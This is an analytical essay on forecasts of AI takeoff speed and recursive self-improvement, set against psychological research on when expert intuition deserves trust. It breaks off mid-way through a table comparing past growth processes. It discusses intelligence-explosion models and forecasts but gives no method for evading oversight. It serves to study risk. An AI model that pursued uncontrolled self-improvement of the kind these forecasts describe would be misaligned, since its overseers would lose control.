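# When intuitions about AI takeoff count as expertise

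## What takeoff is and what people forecast about it

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable than people, and takeoff speed is how long that transition takes. A "hard" or "fast" takeoff would last hours to months, and a "soft" or "slow" one years to decades. Most arguments for a fast takeoff rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. If each round of improvement comes faster than the last, the process is called an intelligence explosion.

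Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, but AI researchers, programmers, inventors and professional forecasters hold strong views on how one would go. Some expect AI to advance from human level to far beyond it within months. Others expect this to take many years, or expect no takeoff at all. People on every side appeal to long experience.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He had sketched it in 1959, and Alan Turing had remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, as Muehlhauser (2012) notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every such activity could build a better machine than any person could, and that machine could build a better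 one again. He called the machine that starts this process an ultraintelligent machine and thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones but declined to guess on what principles.

Good's steps contain no durations. A machine able to design a better one might take a week or twenty years to do so, and the successor might be twice as good or one percent better. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument with timescales. He argued that there will be AI of at least human level, soon after that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and soon after that AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, which he called conservative. He also thought "within years" was reasonable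 for the later steps, and noted that some people would say days for the last one. All of these predictions assume there are no "defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, or a deliberate effort to prevent them.

The very short estimates can come from an arithmetic argument. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a version of it in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, now a well-known theorist of AI risk, condensed it in 1996. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and human-level AI takes over that work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. These times add up to four years, by the end of which there would have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers points out that physics would stop the process somewhere,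 and Yudkowsky later dropped the argument from hardware trends that his version relied on.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes twice as much work as the one before, the designers' greater speed only offsets the extra work, and every round takes two years. If each takes three times as much, the rounds take two years, then three, then four and a half, so progress slows down even though machines are doing all the improving. Researchers call the quantity that separates these cases the returns to research, and estimates of it are still rough.

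Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly enough to cover loops in which people still do nearly all the work and loops whose gains soon fizzle out. Growth can run away towards infinity, as in the four-year sum, only if the time each round of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. That is hard when a round includes a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, which can currently take three months or more according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Growth could still be very fast, but Ord expects it to settle into a slower kind of growth once nobody can make the rounds any shorter.

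### Arrival, acceleration and speed

People who ask when an intelligence explosion will come are often asking three questions: when AI will match people, whether AI research will then accelerate, and how fast and how far capabilities will rise if it does. The answers are fairly independent of one another. Someone can expect human-level AI next year and still expect research to continue at its present pace, because they think good ideas keep getting harder to find and the new AI researchers will only offset that. Someone else can expect research to reach three times its old speed and stay there. Acceleration may also begin before AI matches people at every task, since AI that does half of a researcher's job frees the researcher to spend more time on the other half.

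Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for cases where AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on the next one almost at once, whereas better chips have to wait for factories. They also list what could slow the process. Returns might diminish, experiments might need more computing power than a company has, or training might need more data than exists. A few tasks might be hard to automate and hold up the rest, and some steps take time no matter how many researchers are available. Forecasters who expect a slow takeoff usually have one or more of these limits in mind, while those who expect a fast takeoff have to believe that AI can get around all of them.

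Forecasts of when AI will arrive are also easier to check than forecasts of takeoff speed, which can't be tested until it arrives. Chalmers lists several arrival forecasts. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Yudkowsky, in 1996, expected a singularity by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would come by 2030. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed, and both forecasts were wrong. But Good's error about the date is hardly any evidence about whether an intelligence explosion would follow once the machine existed.

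### The same date, different speeds

The difference between a date and a speed is clearest when the date is fixed. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the AI forecaster Cotra (2026) supposes that in mid-2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the world's scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would make in each calendar year.

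A believer in fast takeoff thinks AI would first improve itself, in software alone, until it was unfathomably superhuman. This would take months, and physical technology would barely change in the meantime. Then, in months or even days, the new AI would produce inventions that people would have needed centuries to reach. A believer in slow takeoff, who agrees about 2028, thinks the self-improvement loop gets going only when machines also do the physical work behind AI, such as making chips and building data centres. The world would still become unrecognisable, but over years. A third person, who also agrees about 2028, thinks automated science would speed research up modestly or merely keep it from stagnating. Cotra suspects that many people who are unworried about AI now hold some form of this third view, expecting AI to match people quite soon but not expecting very much to happen next.

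Working forecasters show a milder version of the same split. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work. Roughly, this means an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up its human researchers instead. They gave chances between 35 and 65 percent that the next milestone, AI better than top human experts at virtually every task, would come before 2028. Part of that spread may come from expecting the first milestone in different months of 2027. The rest is disagreement about how quickly the second would follow, even though the forecasters are a small group that shares its models and evidence.

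Some disputes about takeoff speed are partly about how to measure it. The traditional measure is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and both terms are vague. As Cotra notes, people who expect human-level AI within a year or two tend to mean something less capable by the phrase, and counting from an earlier point makes the takeoff look longer. Her own measure, the pace of physical technology, avoids that vagueness and gives different answers. In the fast scenario above, the most dramatic part of the takeoff inside the AI company would have almost no visible effect on progress in batteries or spacecraft.

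People also commonly measure takeoff speed by economic output. By one definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a case in which this definition misleads. AI might improve gradually for years while it remains a small part of the economy, then quite suddenly come to dominate output. The takeoff would count as fast by economic output even though the technology had improved slowly. Two people who argue over whether takeoff will be "slow" may therefore expect the same course of events but measure it differently.

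### Why so much rests on judgment

Technology forecasters can usually draw on a record of similar cases, but no such record exists for AI that takes over AI research. They instead reason from partial comparisons or build formal models, which need numbers that nobody has observed.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is among the most detailed takeoff forecasts. The project, a forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, simulates the path from AI that can do all of a company's coding to AI that can do all of its research, and then to superintelligence. The group says that data support only some of the inputs and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". Several guesses concern research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, AI's taste improves quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas,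 so each doubling of AI's effect on research takes less time than the last. With the group's middle estimates, improvements in taste alone were not enough for this, and each doubling took about 20 percent longer than the one before. But the doublings did get faster in 38 percent of the simulations. All the simulations used the same equations, so whether there was an explosion depended on the inputs.

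METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how much one such choice can matter. METR measures what AI systems can do. The note's author, Thomas Kwa, had studied the larger model closely and found that a single disputed input could shift its date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The input concerns whether doubling the length of the tasks AI can complete gets easier or harder over time. Kwa cut the model's 33 parameters to 8 in his own version, and described the assumptions behind them as "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. He wanted to check the result against the past, but that was probably impossible because AI did very little AI research before 2025. He also limited his model to when automation arrives. It doesn't model research taste separately, and he warned that superhuman taste could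 make a takeoff faster than his curves suggest.

Forecasters use judgment again after a model has run. Lifland's settings gave a 26 percent chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance of under three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent to allow for things the model left out, such as the automation of hardware production. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo offered a distribution for takeoff speed that he had "just eyeballed". Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on arrival, and in December 2025 he expected little evidence about takeoff in the following year. He thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than the value of any one number. A forecast that comes out of thousands of simulations can still depend mostly on someone's intuition about how research goes. The models are useful because people have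 to state their guesses separately to use them, which lets others see which guesses matter.

By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of AI research. Anthropic, a leading AI company, reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1 percent in March. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Chan and colleagues, who include the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, think preliminary evidence points to a possible intelligence explosion. But the futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself.

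Arguments like these often end in appeals to experience. After the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he expected superintelligence by 2030, a reader named Jim asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day. Jim did, and what he saw there looked nothing like Patel's account. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that he used AI daily too. Kokotajlo has written that he learned over a decade to trust his intuitive sense of where AI was heading, because it had worked pretty well. Jim's confidence comes from using the tools, and Kokotajlo's from earlier guesses that turned out right. Neither man has lived through a takeoff, so it remains an open question whether either one's intuition about it counts as knowledge.

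## When intuition is skill and when it only feels like skill

Psychologists who studied professional judgment in the twentieth century reached opposite conclusions. Some observed firefighters and nurses at work and were impressed by their intuitions. Others tested people who assess patients or job candidates and found that simple arithmetic often did better. Daniel Kahneman, a leading sceptic, and Gary Klein, a leading admirer, spent several years trying to establish where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009), they concluded that an intuition deserves trust when the situation is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a good chance to learn its regularities. They also concluded that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it deserves trust.

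### Two research traditions

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, grew out of research on chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud as they chose a move. The masters quickly came up with a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves and had less idea which were promising (Larrick and Feiler, 2015, *Expertise in Decision Making*). William Chase and Herbert Simon later let players look briefly at a chessboard and then recall the position. Masters did better than novices on positions that occur in real games, but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The masters had learned patterns that occur in chess, which Chase and Simon estimated at 50,000 to 100,000.

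In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting crews, who have no time to list their options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander would imagine carrying it out, go ahead if it seemed to work, and adjust or replace it if it didn't. Collins, in *Expertise*, reproduces Klein's story of a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house. The fire roared back at them. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong, although he couldn't say what, and ordered his men out. The floor they had been standing on then collapsed into a fire below.

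Another study in this tradition looked at nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and drew up a list of signs. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers turned into a training course.

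Kahneman's tradition, known as heuristics and biases, has a more discouraging history. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as how students would do in their courses or whether patients would relapse. Most of the human judges were clinical psychologists. The formulas were more accurate almost every time, although they used only part of the information the psychologists had.

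Kahneman read Meehl's book the following year, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he was getting to know the candidates and could foresee how well each one would do. Feedback from the training school later showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. The feeling of insight still persisted, and Kahneman later named it the illusion of validity.

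The two groups also set different standards for expertise. Klein's colleagues usually count someone as an expert if their peers regard them as among the best in the profession. Kahneman's prefer to compare a professional's judgments with the best possible use of the same information. A clinician who judges patients better than a beginner but worse than a formula can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Some of the apparent conflict between the traditions was therefore about how to define good performance.

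### Recognition and what it requires

Kahneman and Klein both accepted Simon's 1992 definition: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. A nurse who sees that a baby is gravely ill does the same sort of thing as a small child who sees that an animal is a dog, and neither can list the features they relied on.

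If skilled intuition is recognition, it needs cues to recognise. Kahneman and Klein use "validity" to mean how stable the relationship is between the cues a person could observe and what happens next, or between those cues and the results of possible actions. In a high-validity environment, this relationship is strong and lasting, even if nobody has yet put the cues into words. In a zero-validity environment, there is no such relationship, so experience can't produce skill.

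People must also have had an opportunity to learn the cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The amount of practice needed varies. Chase and Simon estimated that chess masters need about 10,000 hours, though Larrick and Feiler cite players who reached grandmaster level in 3,000, and a child needs far fewer than a thousand examples to tell dogs from cats. Talent matters too. When someone has a correct intuition without learning the cues this way, Kahneman and Klein attribute it to luck.

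Chess masters meet both requirements. The rules never change, and a player who makes a bad move usually finds out within the hour. Fire commanders also meet them, because burning buildings very probably give some warning before they collapse, and a commander who has fought many fires has repeatedly seen which signs lead to which outcomes. The neonatal nurses do as well, having cared for many sick babies, whose infections show early signs and soon become obvious.

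Stock pickers lack valid cues, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, people would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Traders get plenty of prompt, exact feedback, but it can't make up for the missing cues. Some will do well for a while by chance, and Kahneman and Klein warn that these people are especially likely to believe they are skilled.

Intuition can also fail because people have had no chance to learn the relevant signs. For example, firefighters may face a skyscraper fire that has unexpectedly damaged the heat shielding on the building's structural supports. Steel weakens predictably as it heats, so the environment may well be regular, but the firefighters have never met such a fire. They do have real experience of ordinary fires, and they may still have a strong feeling about how long the building will stand.

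An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples. A good poker player loses many hands by chance, but some bets are consistently better than others, and players can learn to spot them. In such environments, a single success or failure is weak evidence about a person's skill, and it takes a long run of results to separate skill from luck.

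### Long-range political forecasts

Kahneman and Klein use long-term political forecasting as their example of a nearly hopeless environment for intuition. They relied on a project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from experts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock gave each expert three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below, within or above a certain range, and asked how likely each one was. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. They barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, though they did beat undergraduates. Neither longer experience nor forecasting within their own speciality made them noticeably more accurate.

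Kahneman and Klein attributed the failures to the environment because so many educated people had failed in the same way. They asked readers to imagine that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

That conclusion went further than the data. Tetlock had also found that "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, forecast more accurately than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. In an environment with no validity at all, no style of thinking could have had a lasting advantage. Tetlock has since objected to how people used his results. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out that most of the original forecasts looked one to five years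 ahead, so they had no direct bearing on whether longer forecasts are futile. They add that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

The same article contains some of the missing evidence. Tetlock had also asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to make predictions 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also judged which borders would change. By 2022 all the forecasts could be checked. On nuclear weapons, specialists clearly beat well-educated people from other fields. When specialists thought a country more likely than not to go nuclear within a given period, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. On borders the corresponding figures were 24 and 27 percent, and specialists had no significant advantage by the study's main measure of accuracy.

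Sceptics can object that Tetlock's team chose fairly easy questions about slow-moving events during a calm period of history. The team concedes this and adds that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed. It also notes that the specialists' good results depended heavily on no catastrophe happening. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, while the others put it at 13 percent, so the specialists would have looked worse if there had been a war.

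Even so, the results make it hard to call all political forecasting a zero-validity environment. The spread of nuclear weapons turned out to be more predictable than changes in borders, although both are long-range political questions, so validity has to be judged question by question. The results also complicate the requirement of practice with feedback. Nobody can have learned to make 25-year forecasts by making hundreds of them and seeing how they turned out. The specialists' advantage more likely came from knowing what leads countries to build nuclear weapons and what stops them. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are conditions for trusting an intuition. Someone who doesn't meet them may still have a good argument, which other people can examine without relying on that person's feel for the subject.

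### Experts at one task and not the next

The psychologist James Shanteau had earlier tried to explain why some professions have reliable experts and others don't in *Competence in experts* (1992). He argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable.

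From earlier research Shanteau drew up two lists, which Kahneman and Klein reproduce. Experience had produced real expertise in:

- livestock judges, soil judges and grain inspectors
- astronomers, physicists and mathematicians
- test pilots and chess masters
- accountants and insurance analysts
- photo interpreters.

Experienced people had performed poorly as:

- stockbrokers
- clinical psychologists and psychiatrists
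- college admissions officers and personnel selectors
- court judges
- intelligence analysts.

The work on the first list tends to be repetitive and predictable, and to provide feedback. It mostly concerns things, which don't change while someone is judging them. Work on the second list more often concerns how people will behave, and admissions officers, for example, rarely see how rejected applicants would have done. But a field can move from one list towards the other. Metalworkers once relied almost entirely on feel, but later generations had measurements and theory.

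Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors who are good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe a company, may be much worse at detecting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning real skill at some tasks of a profession and none at others that look similar, and they think it is the norm in professions. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a firm's products will sell but not at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

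Klein and Kahneman had different cases in mind. Klein was thinking of people who do the same task throughout their careers and then meet a situation they have never seen, like the skyscraper fire. He regards the ability to notice that a case is abnormal as part of real expertise. Kahneman was thinking of people who apply knowledge that serves them well for one purpose to another. An intelligence analyst might know a conflict in great detail and be repeatedly right about what will happen next week. Feedback on longer forecasts is slow, sparse and ambiguous, so the analyst can become confident about the next decade too, without anything to check that confidence.

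Skill in one field transfers poorly to others. Larrick and Feiler describe this as one of the main findings of research on expertise, and remark that being able to escape checkmate has nothing to do with being able to detect fraud. *Expertise of Court Judges* (Shanteau and Dalgleish, 2010) accordingly recommends assessing experts on the specific tasks of their job instead of looking for general traits that all experts share. On this view, whether a doctor's intuition is good depends on the doctor and the diagnosis.

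### When experience misleads

Experience can teach people wrong intuitions, which is worse than teaching them nothing. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this is likely "wicked". His best-known example, taken from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that particular patients on his ward were about to come down with typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave many of them the typhoid he had predicted.

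The doctor had plenty of practice, and the feedback was fairly prompt and perfectly clear. Anyone who counted his correct predictions would have thought him brilliant. But the feedback was worthless because his own checking caused the outcomes he predicted.

Feedback may also be missing. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes two of Hogarth's examples. A meteorologist knows how weather systems develop, has good current data, and soon learns accurately whether each forecast was right. An emergency room physician also knows a great deal but has to decide fast, and the patients then go home or to another ward, so the physician seldom learns how they did. After ten years, the physician may have seen thousands of cases and still have very little idea which decisions were mistakes.

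### Confidence

People can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. An intuitive answer comes to mind without effort, usually as the only answer, and people can't observe the process that produced it. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT got it wrong, as did about 90 percent at some less selective ones, though a few seconds of checking would have exposed the error.

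People often arrive at such answers by replacing a hard question with an easier one. When people are told that Julie could read fluently at age four and are asked to guess her final university grades, most immediately think of a grade as impressive as her early reading. They have answered a question about how precocious she was. Early reading is only weakly related to university grades, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average. People can't tell from how the answer feels that they have switched questions.

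Confidence depends heavily on how consistent the available information is. Several weak pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion make a convincing story, even if they all come from one source. In *Strategic decisions*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview, Kahneman said that people who can construct a simple and coherent story will feel confident however poorly grounded it is. Larrick and Feiler report that people who say they are 90 percent sure of a prediction are typically right about 70 percent of the time.

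Some professionals know the limits of their skill. Klein had found that weather forecasters and engineers usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence and send the questioner to someone who knows more. They work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes, much the same conditions that make skill possible. But an outsider can't identify these people by their confidence, because an overconfident amateur may sound equally sure. Kahneman pointed out that organisations tend to choose leaders who sound sure.

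### Why simple formulas often win

Meehl's comparison of judges and formulas led to a large field of research. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies, most of them from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 studies, human judges did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate.

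Kahneman and Klein read this as a finding about environments with weak cues, not as proof that experts are foolish. The formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the people. None of the studies found clinicians missing a strong, obvious cue that a formula had used. People are good at finding strong, simple cues if they get enough practice and quick feedback, but they are bad at finding weak cues and weighting them consistently.

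An experiment by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg shows how much inconsistency harms judgment. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from the results of a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then worked out a formula that used the test's 11 scales to imitate that clinician's judgments. On new patients, the formulas almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated. A formula of this kind contains no knowledge that the clinician lacks, but it always gives the same answer for the same test scores.

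Banks have applied the lesson to personal loans. Few borrowers default and the warning signs are weak, so formulas have largely replaced loan officers' impressions, and decisions have become faster and fairer. But building such a formula requires knowledge of which variables matter, a measurable outcome, and a body of similar cases, in conditions that won't soon change. Where there are no similar cases, nobody can build the formula, and human judgment remains weak.

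### Disputes about the two conditions

Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about situations of intermediate validity. When McKinsey Quarterly asked about business strategy, Klein said that decisions such as entering a market fall short of high validity but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. He would treat a gut feeling as an important data point and then deliberately test it, for instance by imagining how the plan might go wrong. Kahneman would trust experts' intuitions mainly on things they had dealt with many times before, and he trusted them less than Klein did when a problem was unique or nearly so. The disagreement matters most for novel situations that resemble familiar ones in some respects, and the 2009 article has no rule for settling it.

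Others have asked whether meeting both conditions is enough to produce skill. Collins cites a 1991 experiment in which 72 business students played a bidding game 20 times. In the usual version of the game, a company is worth 50 percent more to the buyer than to the seller, but only the seller knows its value, which is equally likely to be any amount from zero to a maximum. The seller accepts any bid that covers that value. If the seller accepts a $60 bid, the company is worth between $0 and $60 to the seller, or $30 on average. It is therefore worth an average of $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on the average purchase. The same logic applies to every bid, so the best bid is zero. Although the students saw the result after each round, only 5 of the 72 worked this out.

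Collins concludes from this that expertise may fail to develop even in an environment that meets the conditions. Kahneman and Klein could reply that they said only that skill will "eventually" develop in people with enough talent, and 20 rounds are not many. The feedback also may not have been unequivocal. In the usual version, about a third of purchases make a profit by luck, so a student who bids too much is rewarded fairly often. The experiment is still a useful warning that prompt feedback isn't necessarily informative.

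Another complaint is that Kahneman and Klein made wickedness sound like a fixed property of a field. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* argues that Hogarth used the term for the setting in which a person learns, and that people can improve that setting. Medicine is full of valid cues, but an emergency room is a bad place to learn them. A hospital could improve it by telling doctors what happened to their former patients. Investors can write down their reasons for each decision and review them once they know the results. A later paper on kind and wicked environments, quoted in Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), also distinguishes the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it.

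The point is sound, but it applies only to the opportunity to learn, which Kahneman and Klein had already separated from validity, meaning how reliably the available cues predict outcomes. An investor who keeps a diary can spot mistakes they would otherwise forget or play down, but if the share price already reflects every public clue, the diary can't supply one that would have helped. It also helps to separate the setting where someone learns from the setting where they judge, because they may learn in excellent conditions and then have to judge where the old cues no longer work.

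### Four questions to ask of an intuition

Kahneman later reduced the test to two questions, which Caulfield (2011) quotes in *Two Educational Contexts*. They concern whether the environment is regular enough to allow predictions, and whether the professionals have had an adequate opportunity to learn its regularities. Hogarth's longer list, which Commoncog reproduces, also covers luck, distorted feedback and a person's actual record. Together they come to four questions that anyone can put to a claimed intuition:

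1. **Is the environment regular enough?** Something that people can observe beforehand has to be stably related to what happens afterwards. If nothing is, experience can't help, however long it is.
2. **Has this person made this same judgment many times?** Practice at a task that merely looks similar may have built confidence without building skill.
3. **Was the feedback quick, clear and undistorted?** The person must have learned how earlier judgments turned out, and must not have caused the outcomes by acting on them.
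4. **Do the person's past judgments, scored against what happened, show more than luck?** This needs a list that includes the misses. A good record can justify some trust when the answers to the other questions are uncertain, but only for judgments of the kind on the list.

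## The argument that nobody has takeoff expertise

If intuition becomes skilled only through practice with feedback, then there is a short argument that nobody has a skilled intuition about takeoff:

1. Skilled intuition requires valid cues and repeated feedback on judgments of the same kind.
2. Nobody has ever observed a takeoff, so nobody has had feedback on a forecast of one.
3. Nothing that people have observed is similar enough to a takeoff for skill at judging it to carry over.
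4. Therefore, nobody's intuition about takeoff is skilled.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, made a similar argument about predictions of when AI would match people. They checked AI forecasting for the task features that Shanteau and other psychologists had linked to good and bad expert performance. AI forecasters were guessing about a machine that had never existed, and most would get no feedback. The only clearly favourable feature Armstrong and Sotala found was that people expect some errors.

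Armstrong and Sotala also thought they had confirmed this with data. In a set of 95 predictions, those by experts looked just like those by non-experts. But AI Impacts, in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column. Armstrong and Sotala had taken the column to show whether the predictor was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Good and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, which removes that evidence but doesn't affect their reasoning about the task.

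### Being right without practice

The premise about skilled intuition applies only to judgments that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. Kahneman and Klein treat deliberate calculation, such as working out 17 × 24, as a different process. Nobody needs years of practice at that particular multiplication to get it right, and anyone who doubts the answer can check the steps. Larrick and Feiler likewise distinguish expertise, which comes from experience and training, from the ability to reason.

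Physicists once predicted a runaway process that nobody had ever produced. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how Enrico Fermi's team started the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. The key number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

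Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. His team suppressed the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons, then pulled one out a little at a time. After each step, the neutron level rose and flattened out. Before the last step, Fermi said the level would keep climbing this time, and it did, doubling every two minutes.

The pile's k was 1.0006. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, and without them k would have been only 0.9946, so the late neutrons limited how fast the reaction could grow. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, about 0.6 percent higher, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did. Fermi knew this from his understanding of neutrons and uranium, since there had been no earlier runaway reactions to learn from.

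So people can be right about the speed of something unprecedented. But forecasters of takeoff don't understand AI research nearly as well as Fermi understood his pile. Yudkowsky himself thought nobody knew enough about how hard it is to improve thinking algorithms to make a prediction as exact as Fermi's. He hoped only to settle the rougher question of whether self-improvement would fizzle out or run away.

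The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) draw a similar contrast with asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scientists have never observed the largest impacts, but they have observed thousands of small ones. From these they can work out how frequency falls with size, extend that relationship to larger asteroids, and estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. This works because asteroids are a purely physical system. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about forecasts of human extinction, but forecasts of takeoff speed also depend on technological progress, for which nobody has a comparable theory.

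Takeoff forecasts contain real mathematics, but forecasters have to choose the equations first. They often assume that the rate at which an AI's capability improves is proportional to some power of that capability. Ord points out that the forecasts depend heavily on this convenient assumption. Under it, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time, which isn't true of faster-than-exponential growth in general.

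To see how much this matters, suppose that capability, A, starts at 2.72 and improves at a rate of A²/2.72 per year. It goes to infinity after one year. If A instead improves at a rate of A × ln A per year, where ln is the natural logarithm, it starts from the same level at the same pace and also grows faster than an exponential. But it never reaches infinity, and after one year it has grown less than sixfold. After four months, the two curves stand at 1.50 and 1.49 times their starting level, so it might not be possible to tell them apart even with careful measurement.

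Each of these results follows necessarily from its equation, but mathematics can't show which equation, if either, describes AI research. Forecasters choose one partly by argument and partly by feel, then guess many of the inputs, as the AI Futures Project did. They need practice and feedback to make those choices and guesses well, but not to do the calculations that connect them.

The argument that nobody has takeoff expertise doesn't apply when someone gives reasons that readers can check. Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff partly because he sees no sign in the fossil record that evolution needed ever more effort for each gain in human ancestors' intelligence. Readers can compare that claim with the fossil evidence, and the argument only rules out accepting his conclusion on his authority.

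### Feedback on a single event

It is hard to deny that nobody has had feedback on a complete takeoff. AI was doing a growing share of AI research by late 2026, so a takeoff has arguably begun, and people who forecast that share are finding out whether they were right. But this feedback covers only the start of the process, and the two curves above show how little the start may reveal about what comes later.

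Even a complete takeoff would provide very little practice. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, notes that long-term questions don't allow many rounds of predicting, checking the result and improving. Takeoff may allow only one round, which would be too few to train anyone's intuition.

### Comparisons with the past

People who feel they know how a takeoff would go often have some earlier process in mind. Yudkowsky collected many candidates, which behaved very differently from one another:

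| Past process | What happened | What it suggests about AI improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Each equal gain in playing strength required several times more computing power | The gains soon fizzle out |
| Scientific research | The number of papers doubled about every 27 years, but the world did not obviously change faster | Extra researchers barely make up for harder problems |
| The world economy | Output grew roughly exponentially as people reinvested what they had made | Growth speeds up gradually, across the whole economy |
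| Human evolution | Later gains in intelligence did not take ten times as long as earlier ones | The gains continue, and speed up once AI does the improving |

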